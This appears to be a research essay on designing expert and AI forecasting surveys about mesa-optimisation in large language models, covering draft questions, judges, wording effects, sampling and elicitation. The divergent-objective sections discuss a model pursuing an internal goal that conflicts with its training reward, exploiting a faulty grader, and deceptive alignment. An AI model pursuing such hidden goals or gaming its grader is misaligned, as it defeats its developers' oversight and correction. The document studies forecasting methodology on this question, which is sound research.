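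All this assumes that judges never accept a false demonstration. If p is the probability of appearance, s the chance that judges accept a real case in time and f the chance that they accept a case when there is none, then

P(yes) = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With p = 5%, s = 50% and f = 10%, the probability of a yes is 12%, more than twice the probability that mesa-optimisation exists. This matters most for the divergent-objective sense, because many experts may consider it unlikely and the evidence for it is easy to misread.

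### Three draft questions

The drafts below share these definitions. A large model is a general-purpose language model whose training took at least 10²⁴ operations, according to its developer or, if the developer gives no figure, the judges' estimate. Researchers have "shown" something if they have published it in enough detail for others to repeat, a second team that shares no authors or employer with the first has repeated it on the same model, and more than 70% of at least thirty judges accept that it meets the criteria. The model must be the version its developer released, so a copy that researchers trained further to produce the behaviour does not count.

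For the in-context-learning sense, the question could be:

> Will researchers show by 31 December 2031 that a large model released by 31 December 2028 learns from examples in ordinary text by running an optimisation algorithm in its activations?

Researchers must identify what the algorithm fits, which error it reduces and which activations hold the current fit. They must also change those activations partway through an input and correctly predict the model's later answers, on at least three kinds of task.

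The main loophole is that almost any calculation minimises something. For instance, the average of several numbers is also the value with the smallest total squared distance from them, so a model that merely averaged the outputs in its examples might pass. The criteria could rule this out by requiring at least two successive fits, with a smaller error in the later one. A developer could also release a very large MesaNet, which optimises by design, and the answer would then be yes. The draft should therefore require that the model learned the algorithm in training. Organisers who only want to know whether large models optimise, whatever the reason, should leave that requirement out.

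For the planning sense:

> Will researchers show by 31 December 2031 that a large model released by 31 December 2028 compares at least two courses of action in its activations, and picks one, before writing out any part of any of them?

Here the evidence must show how the model represents both candidates and what quantity ranks them. Raising the losing candidate's rank must switch the model's choice in more than half of new cases, and random changes of the same size must switch it in fewer than a tenth.

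Read literally, this draft question describes every language model. They all score the tokens they could produce next and pick among them, so they compare candidate outputs by a criterion. The question must therefore require that the candidates differ in something at least twenty tokens ahead, and that the words leading up to it change when the choice changes. This requirement also excludes choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. Written reasoning needs a separate question, or respondents will differ over whether to count it.

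The "more than half" rule also needs a margin for error. The rhyme experiment on Gemma-3-27B, for example, used too few prompts to rule out a true success rate below half. Requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above half would be safer.

For the divergent-objective sense:

> Will researchers show by 31 December 2031 that a large model released by 31 December 2028 uses the same criterion to plan across unrelated tasks, and that this criterion conflicts with what its training rewarded?

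The model must first meet the criteria for planning. The same internal goal must then control its choices in at least three unrelated kinds of task, even when the prompt assigns a different goal. The condition about prompts rules out role-play. In test cases that researchers fixed in advance, the model must also choose an option that its training reward scores lower, even though it internally represents the higher-scoring option. The requirement that it represent the higher-scoring option rules out ordinary mistakes.

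This draft is still the weakest of the three. A model that exploits a faulty grader is doing what training rewarded, so it would not count, although many respondents would want it to. The judges could instead compare the model's choices with the developer's published rules of conduct, which would include such cases but mix outer and inner alignment failures. Only the developer can run its training reward on new cases, so a company could prevent a yes answer by refusing to do so. The judges should therefore be able to accept an outside reconstruction of the reward. They should also rate the seriousness of any divergence separately, because it may be harmless, as it was in the Sokoban network.

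Organisers can test the drafts on cases that researchers already understand:

| Known case | Relevant draft | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| MesaNet | In-context learning | No: too small, and its designers built in the optimiser |
| Sokoban network | Planning | No: too small, and not a language model |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku preparing a rhyme | Planning | No: nobody has shown a ranking of alternatives |
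| Reasoning models that try approaches in text | Planning | No: the comparison takes place in writing |
| Models that researchers trained to misbehave | Divergent objective | No: researchers produced the behaviour on purpose |

An organiser who thinks one of these verdicts is wrong needs to change the criteria before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise, an expert may predict correctly and still be scored as wrong. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, notes that traders have likewise coined a word for people who foresee an event correctly but lose their bet on a technicality.

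Tighter criteria also have a drawback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* warns that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, by which time the answers may be useless, and recommends a portfolio of questions. The three drafts form a small portfolio of this kind, ranging from the in-context-learning question, which is the easiest to settle but has the least bearing on safety, to the divergent-objective question, which matters most but may never get a clear answer.

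### Who decides the answer

No instrument directly measures whether a model plans, so somebody has to judge the evidence. Organisers can appoint a panel, ask the respondents to vote later, or name a single judge.

One published forecasting question uses a panel of philosophers of mind and machine-learning researchers to judge a claim very close to the planning sense. The answer is yes if interpretability research convinces more than 70% of the panel that some model regularly assigns values to outcomes, assigns probabilities to outcomes given each action, and picks the action with the highest expected value. This test misses models that only approximate the procedure, a limitation acknowledged in the question's notes. A panel can weigh kinds of evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, and its members can correct each other. But someone has to recruit and pay the panel years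 later, and the result depends on who sits on it.

Chance matters a good deal in a small panel. If 60% of all qualified experts would accept the evidence, a panel of ten drawn at random from them would reach the necessary eight votes about 17% of the time. If 80% would accept it, the panel would fall short about 32% of the time. With a hundred members, the probability of each error falls to between 1% and 2%.

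A panel's task is easier when it votes on a narrow statement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of AI experts. One question is whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Five mathematicians from the relevant field decide whether assistance was substantial by voting on whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. A yes also requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. Because of this gap between appearance and demonstration, a proof found just before the deadline could count as a no.

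LEAP settles some other questions by asking its own members. Panellists first described the main cognitive limitations of AI in free text, and the organisers grouped the answers into seven, such as shallow reasoning and lack of long-term memory. The next survey asked what percentage of the panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each was still a serious limitation. In January 2031 the institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, whether each still is, and the percentage who agree will be the answer. The same method would work for mesa-optimisation, and it is cheap and always yields a result. However, it measures opinion, so if most of the panel is wrong, forecasters score better by predicting the mistake than by predicting the truth. Respondents could also vote to make their own forecasts come true. Murphy and colleagues plan to discourage this with scoring methods that reward honest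 answers by comparing them with other people's.

A single judge is the simplest arrangement. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote and will judge a question on the prediction market Manifold, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…?* It resolves yes if anyone finds a pattern of thought in a language model that would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His examples rule out finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, because early AI programs could represent such facts. They also rule out finding linear regression, so this market might resolve no even if the in-context-learning draft clearly resolves yes.

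A named judge can answer traders' questions about particular cases, which a fixed text cannot do, and Yudkowsky sometimes did so in the market's comments. One trader asked for the simplest behaviour whose explanation would count, and Yudkowsky replied "Being able to talk like a person." The trader wanted something narrower to research. Another pointed to a paper in which linear transformers had discovered a new optimisation algorithm. This fits part of the description, but the market is about large language models. In an earlier copy of the market page, the first trader also argued that if people came to understand language models completely and the market still did not resolve yes, the criterion was probably incoherent.

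A named judge may also have a stake in the result. Yudkowsky sold all his shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but he is still judging his own prediction, because the market's text describes the market as a way to assert that nobody will have decoded such a pattern by the deadline. Manifold Markets' *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* gives its judge less discretion. The answer is no unless models meet the criteria on two standard reasoning benchmarks. If real confusion remains, the judge decides on their best understanding. The judge also promises not to trade.

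How much freedom to give the people who resolve the question depends on how far they can be trusted. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, contrasts judges, to whom legislators can leave ambiguous cases, with accountants, who need detailed rules because their clients press them to cheat. It adds that the people who write the rules can have conflicts of interest too. Few experts on mesa-optimisation are neutral about it, and some work for companies whose models the question concerns, which favours having a large panel make the final decision using detailed criteria. A named judge would still be useful for answering queries while forecasts are open, provided everyone can see the answers.

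### When a vote share passes for a probability

LEAP also relied on a later vote to settle a question about AI progress in general. This led to a dispute, and anyone who copies the method risks a similar one. Respondents read three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each as the best match. The institute at first reported the average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

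Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected mainly that the slow scenario already contained a lot of progress and that there was no scenario in which AI barely improved. The slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard argued that this range of scenarios might have pushed answers towards faster progress. Software agents have since made the freelance example look less ambitious, but the objection to the range does not depend on that example.

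The other objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. To see why, suppose a respondent tries to give the expected share. It follows from the formula for false demonstrations above, with s and f now standing for the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid and if it was not. An answer of 23% then fits very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
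|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |

One of LEAP's authors replied in the comments, in a personal capacity. They said that "best matching" covered futures slower than the slow scenario, that more scenarios would have tired respondents, and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range. They defended using a later vote on the grounds that it lets the organisers reward accuracy, and at first also defended presenting the results as probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute later changed the wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the survey. Both now give 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

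The correction fixed the report but could not recover what respondents had meant. At least one later said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. A survey on mesa-optimisation should first ask for the expert's own probability. It can then ask what share of the panel would say yes if the claim were true, and what share if it were false. Researchers can score those answers later and use them together to see how much an expert trusts the panel.

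The author also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. A commenter replied that the question mixed disagreement about present capabilities with disagreement about future progress, and suggested asking about the two separately. Questions about mesa-optimisation need the same separation, because experts disagree about whether it exists now.

### Already, never and the years between

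The two standard ways to ask when something will happen are to name years and ask for the probability by each one, and to name probabilities and ask for the year by which each is reached. Grace and colleagues used both in their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 34 years, and the second group gave the same chance within 17 years. Fixed years had also produced later answers in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

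For mesa-optimisation, fixed probabilities have a further drawback. Let a be an expert's probability that it has already appeared, n the probability that it never will, and G(t) the probability that it appears by year t if it appears in the future at all. The probability that it has appeared by year t is then

F(t) = a + (1 − a − n) × G(t)

With a = 30%, n = 20% and G(2031) = 40%, the probability by 2031 is 50%. This expert can't name a future year at which the probability reaches 10%, because it is already higher. They also can't name a year for 90%, because the probability never exceeds 80%. If the form requires a year, they will have to invent one.

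The usual analysis can also rule out the beliefs that mesa-optimisation has already appeared or that it never will. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero in the present and approaches 100%, so it leaves no probability for either belief. That is tolerable for a question about machines that do every task better than people, which plainly did not exist in 2023, but it would distort answers about mesa-optimisation.

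It would be better to ask each expert for the probability that mesa-optimisation has already appeared, that it will have appeared by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, and that it never will. In the draft questions, "already" corresponds to a release deadline of 31 December 2026. "Never" also needs a definition, since an expert might mean that no large model will plan internally, or only that nobody will ever prove that one does. To measure the effect of the format, organisers could give a random subset of the experts fixed probabilities and ask for the year each will be reached, accepting "already" or "never" as answers.

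### How far wording moves the answers

Rewording a question can shift answers by more than most experts actually disagree. Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Bouchard attributes it essentially to the change from "tasks" to "occupations", but the questions differed in other ways too. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues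 say they do not know what caused the gap.

Wording had a smaller effect on answers about danger. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the answer format. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, as Bouchard recounts it, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard objected to calling this a framing effect. In their view, it is a problem of measuring low probabilities, whereas framing mainly concerns how a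 question is phrased. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the estimate any easier to use. The examples may also have influenced the answers as much as the "1 in X" format did, since they drew attention to very rare events.

Some experts will probably give the divergent-objective question a very low probability, and a form that accepts only whole percentages would force them to choose between 0% and 1%. The form should accept smaller values, and it could show anyone who answers below about 1% the same figure as "1 in X" so that they can confirm or change it. The survey should also give different wordings to random parts of the sample, as the AI Impacts surveys did. If two wordings of the planning question produce medians ten years apart, readers will know not to rely on a three-year difference between groups of experts.

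### How much detail respondents will accept

Precise questions take longer to answer. In 2026 the organisers of a monthly set of polls on AI alignment asked members of an online forum how strongly they believed a series of short statements. The organisers said the poll would take less than five minutes, and 15 alignment researchers had already answered it. Footnotes explained some terms, including role-playing, which was defined as behaviour that comes from a persona suggested by the set-up, or from misunderstanding the task, as opposed to stable goals that persist across contexts. The divergent-objective sense depends on that distinction.

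One reader wanted to take part but did not know how to answer. They asked whether the statement that benchmarks will become useless meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of benchmarks, whether it covered current or future ones, and how useless they had to be. Their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on such details. They recommended making every question precise enough to publish on Metaculus, and accepted that fewer people would then take part. An organiser agreed that ambiguity was a problem, but expected that clarifying the questions would make the survey less accessible. One participant had changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment what the organisers meant.

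Quick polls can show roughly where a community stands, but they can't support a forecast of when models will plan internally. A committed panel will read more detailed questions. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, long enough to read a page of criteria for each of the three drafts. Despite extensive checks beforehand, forecasters still interpreted a question about AI in schools in opposite ways, and the organisers had to drop it from their analysis.

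Organisers can catch misreadings of a question by asking respondents to classify a few known cases before they forecast. An expert who thinks the Sokoban network would settle the planning question has missed that it covers only large language models, and can reread the criteria before giving a date.

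## Who is able to answer

To answer the draft questions well, a respondent has to understand the claim, know what researchers have found inside models, have some idea of how training will change, and be practised at turning this knowledge into probabilities. Probably very few people meet all four requirements. Each group that organisers might invite is strong on some of them and has its own reasons for leaning towards early or late dates.

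### General machine-learning researchers

People who publish at the large machine-learning conferences know how training works and what different network designs can do. There are enough of them for organisers to draw a random sample. Few have careers that depend on whether mesa-optimisation is real, but many have never come across the claim that it is.

The best figures on this come from Field, who emailed 1,090 people with at least a year's experience in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper. Most were authors at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences. About 100 were doctoral students, about 20 were his LinkedIn contacts, and most of the safety researchers who answered came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. He received 111 answers and reports that 66.3% were from academics, 16.3% from people in industry, 9.3% from safety researchers and 8.1% from others. No whole numbers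 of people out of 111 give those percentages, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86 do, so about 25 respondents probably never stated their occupation. His averages for safety researchers are all consistent with just seven people, which makes his comparisons between professions weak.

The survey asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Same, academics only | Know it well or fairly well |
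|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seek the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 80% | 8% |

Of the respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and a further 16% knew a little about it. The paper's abstract understates this by saying that only 21% had "heard of" the concept.

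Mesa-optimisation was not on the list, but it comes from the same literature as instrumental convergence and is at least as specialised. A reasonable guess is that between 8% and 21% of such a sample would know it well or fairly well. Field suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply, so the share among all machine-learning researchers is probably lower still.

However, respondents who don't know a term may still understand the idea. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains networks does this routinely.

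### Knowing the term and being worried

Respondents who knew the safety terms also held different opinions from those who did not. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. If organisers of a survey on mesa-optimisation admit only people who know the term, they will therefore hear disproportionately from people who are already worried, but if they admit everyone, many of the answers will be guesses about an unfamiliar word.

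The dilemma is easy to exaggerate, because knowing about instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Excluding people who haven't read the literature mostly removes uninformed answers if reading it makes people worried, but it biases the result if worried people seek out the literature.

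Field thinks scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his experiment gives this little support. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. With only about 20 readers per text, he could have missed a moderate effect, and a few minutes' reading does not make someone familiar with a field. Still, the result is mildly reassuring for organisers who want to brief their respondents, because it suggests that a short text will not persuade people of its writer's views.

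The draft questions don't use the term "mesa-optimisation", so respondents don't need to know it. General researchers still need a briefing of perhaps two pages, because they can't learn about the Sokoban network or the rhyming experiments from the questions. Two people who disagree about mesa-optimisation should write the briefing together, covering the main experiments and the disputes about them but leaving out anyone's forecasts.

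After the briefing, organisers can check comprehension by asking respondents to classify known cases. Excluding those who fail could bias the results. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers pass and give an average probability of 20%, while the 40 who fail average 5%. Dropping those 40 raises the overall average from 14% to 20%. The higher average may reflect better understanding, or sceptics may just have skimmed the briefing. Organisers should give respondents who fail an explanation and a second attempt, then report the results both with and without those who fail again.

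Organisers can also measure the briefing's influence. A random half of the general researchers would read it before answering, and the other half would answer first, then read it and revise. If the second half's answers shift in the same direction after reading, the briefing is influencing them.

The groups still differ, so organisers should report each group's answers separately. In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry respondents differed by two points on a five-point scale over whether catastrophic risks are overstated, though there were few of them. An average would hide a gap of that size and would depend mostly on how many people from each group replied.

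### Interpretability and alignment researchers

Interpretability researchers know the evidence best. They can distinguish an experiment that shows planning from one that shows only a representation of a later word, and they have a sense of how long a convincing demonstration would take. However, few of them have a record as forecasters. They may also have chosen this work because they expect to find intelligible structure in networks, and so tend to overestimate how likely a planner is to exist and how soon someone will find it. Some of them would produce the demonstration themselves, which gives them both advance knowledge and a reason to want the answer to be yes.

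Alignment researchers know the arguments and definitions, but they form a small and unusual population. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report on about 125 of them surveyed by the company AE Studio. Nearly all came through one post on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI risk, and the company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women about nine to one, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Four described themselves as conservative. They came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. That is more than 20 leaders, which would be unlikely in a sample this size from a large profession. The survey can't separate traits of the field from traits of the forum's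 readers.

The survey also asked respondents to predict what their colleagues would say. Their predictions were accurate about which research directions the community found promising, but wrong about timing. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but thought that the community did. Berg and colleagues similarly found that most respondents thought alignment research was compatible with making AI more capable, but predicted that others would disagree. So organisers can't rely on a few well-connected people to report what the field believes. They should also collect each person's forecast before anyone sees the others', because respondents may otherwise defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

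Open invitations tend to attract young and worried respondents in other parts of AI forecasting too. The research organisation Epoch AI reported that 73% of the people who entered a survey on AI progress in 2025 claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and that four in five of these had five years or less. Three-quarters of all entrants gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. That is a larger share than in the AI Impacts survey of published researchers, although the questions differed somewhat.

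### Who accepts an invitation

Suppose a fraction r of the people invited reply, their average answer is R, and the average among the people who don't reply would have been N. The survey's average then misses the average of everyone invited by

(1 − r) × (R − N)

If the people who reply give an average answer of 30%, those who don't would have averaged 15%, and one person in ten replies, the survey's average is too high by 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 percentage points. With the same gap and a 75% response rate, the error is under 4 points. Sending more invitations does not reduce this error, so it is better to follow up persistently with a small sample than to email thousands of people once.

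The Forecasting Research Institute put considerable effort into recruiting its LEAP panel. Murphy and colleagues defined four kinds of expert that policymakers would be likely to consult, and listed candidates for each. The computer scientists were highly cited researchers, sampled across age groups, and people who had written top-rated conference papers. The economists had written on AI or belonged to an established panel of leading economists. Industry candidates had contributed to leading models or worked for well-funded AI companies, and policy candidates were research staff at institutions prominent in the debate. Panellists are paid $2,000 a year for twelve surveys, plus prizes for accuracy.

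| Group | People on the lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Invited experts could recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. After the organisers added people from other sources and regrouped everyone by current job, the panel had 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The number completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by only 4%.

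Murphy and colleagues had gathered background information on the people they invited, so they could compare respondents with invitees. The two groups had similar experience and citation counts. But 14% of invitees had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 28% of respondents. The definition of these ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, so the gap partly reflects how much more readily such people reply. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and only 8% of respondents.

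The organisers corrected for this by reweighting, giving more weight to the answers of under-represented people and less to those of over-represented people. This did not change LEAP's main results. Reweighting could matter more for mesa-optimisation, because people who work on AI safety probably differ from their colleagues more on this subject than on topics such as how much electricity AI will use. If those with ties to effective altruism gave an average of 40% and everyone else 10%, the panel's average would be 18.4% without reweighting and 14.2% if reweighting reduced the first group's share to 14%. However, reweighting assumes that the laboratory staff who replied resemble those who did not, which the data cannot confirm.

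LEAP's methods suit a survey on mesa-optimisation better than its membership does. The panel has no group for interpretability, and its computer scientists qualified through their prominence in AI as a whole. Its four groups differed only slightly in their answers, but the questions rarely depended on what happens inside a model.

### Staff of leading laboratories

Some laboratory employees can examine models before release, know exactly what training rewarded, and see experiments that their employer hasn't published. They could know something that no outsider does about whether mesa-optimisation has already appeared. Most of their colleagues work on other things, so they could not have this knowledge.

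Employees of AI companies have interests that can bias their answers in either direction. An employee who owns shares has a reason to doubt that the company's models have objectives of their own, particularly if the answer might reach a regulator or a journalist. A member of a safety team has a reason to believe it, because they depend on colleagues taking such dangers seriously. Neither bias requires dishonesty, since people find it easier to believe what suits them.

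Non-response may distort the results more than biased answers do. The people with the most relevant private knowledge are the most likely to have signed agreements that prevent them from sharing it. If those who have seen worrying results decline to take part and those who have seen none reply, the laboratory group's answers will be too reassuring, and reweighting cannot correct this.

A neutral organisation should hold the answers from company staff, publish only results combined across all companies, and make written reasons optional. It can ask whether non-public information affected a forecast without asking what the information was, although some employers may not allow even that. It can also ask respondents for separate probabilities that their employer's models and competitors' models will have a divergent objective. If staff at every company think their own models are less likely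 than the others' to have one, some of them must be wrong, and loyalty becomes a more likely explanation than private knowledge.

### Superforecasters

Superforecasters are experienced at assigning probabilities and usually have no professional stake in the answer. Most of those on LEAP's panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Non-response is hardly a problem with this group, since LEAP's organisers invited 67 and 60 joined. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the experts.

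Superforecasters lack technical knowledge, and most would need the same briefing as general researchers. They may also have learned a habit from forecasting that suits this subject badly. On most forecasting questions, the safe bet is that little will change, and about 70% of those on Metaculus, for instance, resolve to no. That is a sensible starting point for predicting whether someone will demonstrate planning by a given date. It is less helpful for judging whether models already plan, because that dispute is about the present. Superforecasters' records on AI questions can help to settle the separate question of how their accuracy compares with that of experts.

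### AI forecasting systems

AI systems now forecast news events about as well as the best people. Metaculus runs tournaments that pit ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, against a team of the ten best AI systems, which programmers build from language models and search tools. On a question with listed outcomes, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(p_AI / p_professionals)

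where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, or about 1% less. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so neither team was clearly better. The professionals came out ahead on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the AI team's wins were larger.

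The gap shrank again in the next tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives an average of −0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system, down from nine of ten in spring. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so organisers who want AI forecasts should choose a few good systems instead of averaging many.

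The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result on another benchmark, where several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison uses forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment, a company whose business is human forecasting, replied in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions can be answered from public records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, and that some systems may be reusing market prices. Dominus (2026) gives the second objection some support, calculating in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown. A system asked about mesa-optimisation would have no well-informed market price to reuse.

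A good record of forecasting news events is weak evidence that someone can forecast how claims about model internals will resolve. The questions in the Metaculus tournaments, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, resolve within months against published figures, whereas a verdict on whether a model plans internally depends on how judges interpret experiments.

More direct evidence comes from tests of research judgement. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which AI research ideas will work. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing and beat 25 human experts by a large margin. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts on eight AI research tasks with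 less than half the experimental computing. Models did worse at judging proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals, and the best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Because the test measures agreement with researchers, it would penalise a model that was right when they were wrong.

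These results suggest that AI systems are good at predicting experiments with a measurable outcome, and less reliable where the experts' own standard is a matter of judgement. The planning question involves both, so an AI system might be good at predicting whether a second team will reproduce a result but bad at predicting whether a panel will accept that result as planning.

Two further problems are specific to forecasting systems built on language models. First, the systems are not independent of one another. Of the ten best-placed outside teams that answered a Metaculus survey about their methods, nine used GPT-5.4. Second, the systems are built on the kind of model that the question is about. Developers train models in how to talk about their own goals, so a low probability for divergent objectives might reflect that training more than the evidence.

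It still makes sense to include AI systems, since they are cheap and can read the whole literature, but their answers should be reported separately and kept out of the human average. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a precedent from political science, shows expert, community and AI probabilities side by side, with the AI systems' reasons.

### A sampling plan

A workable survey could aim for answers from 200 people and five AI systems:

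| Group | Answers | Where to find them | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| General machine-learning researchers | 60 | Random sample of 300 recent authors at the main conferences | Largest and most varied group, and half must answer before the briefing |
| Interpretability researchers outside the laboratories | 40 | Everyone who has published an experiment that changed a model's activations in the past three years | They know the evidence best |
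| Alignment researchers outside the laboratories | 40 | Authors of papers and staff lists, at most four per organisation | Enough to compare with the other groups without letting one circle dominate |
| Staff of leading laboratories | 30 | At least four companies, at most eight people from each, half of them in safety or interpretability | Private knowledge is valuable, but recruitment is hard |
| Superforecasters | 30 | People with a proven record on resolved questions | They provide an outside check, and most will accept |
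| AI forecasting systems | 5 | Strong performers in live tournaments, built on different developers' models | More systems would mostly repeat the same opinions |

Groups larger than 40 would bring little benefit. If the probabilities within a group have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average of 40 people has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Four times as many people would halve that margin, but the error from non-response could easily be larger than this 4-point reduction. Two groups of 40 would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Groups of this size are therefore big enough to detect the large disagreements that matter for planning research.

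At LEAP's rate of about $167 per survey, paying 200 people would cost around $33,000. The hardest target to meet is probably the 60 general researchers, because one in five would have to reply. That is about twice the response rate Field and LEAP achieved, though a single paid survey is less work than LEAP's monthly ones. Personal invitations and several reminders should help.

Organisers should also pick 40 people at random from those who never reply and ask them one question that takes less than two minutes to answer, such as whether they think today's large models plan internally. Comparing their answers with the main sample's gives a rough estimate of R − N, the difference between respondents and non-respondents, which reweighting cannot reveal.

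Some people will fit more than one group. Anyone employed by a leading laboratory should count as laboratory staff, whatever they study, because their job gives them both their access and their conflicts of interest. Other researchers who qualify for both interpretability and alignment should count under interpretability, because that group is harder to fill. Organisers should publish these rules before sending invitations, so that nobody can rearrange the groups after seeing the answers.

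## How the answers are drawn out

The same 200 people could give different answers to the same question depending on whether they saw each other's estimates, discussed them and could revise them. Researchers in other fields have developed several procedures for collecting expert judgements, which differ mainly in how much contact the experts have with each other and whether the group's final answer comes from the experts themselves or from a formula.

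### Mapping concepts before asking for numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project argued that organisers should find out which concepts experts share, and which they dispute, before asking for any probabilities. In many fields organisers can draw a diagram of the problem, have experts correct it and then collect a probability for each part, but experts on AI safety disagree about the diagram itself. Averaging their dates can hide whether one expert gave a later date than another because they expect slower progress or because they doubt that training tends to produce goals at all.

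The project used an interview based on card sorting, a technique from anthropology and sociology. The interviewer gives the expert a set of cards, each with a term from AI or AI safety, and asks them to think aloud while grouping the cards in a way that helps to explain the terms. The expert can add missing terms and copy a card that belongs in several groups. The interviewer asks why they grouped certain cards together, how the groups relate and whether other people would agree. The output is the final arrangement and the interviewer's notes.

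For mesa-optimisation, the cards could include "search", "goal", "in-context learning", "written reasoning", "role-play" and "deceptive alignment". An expert who groups "written reasoning" with "search" will probably read a question about planning differently from one who separates them. Organisers would find this out in time to change the question.

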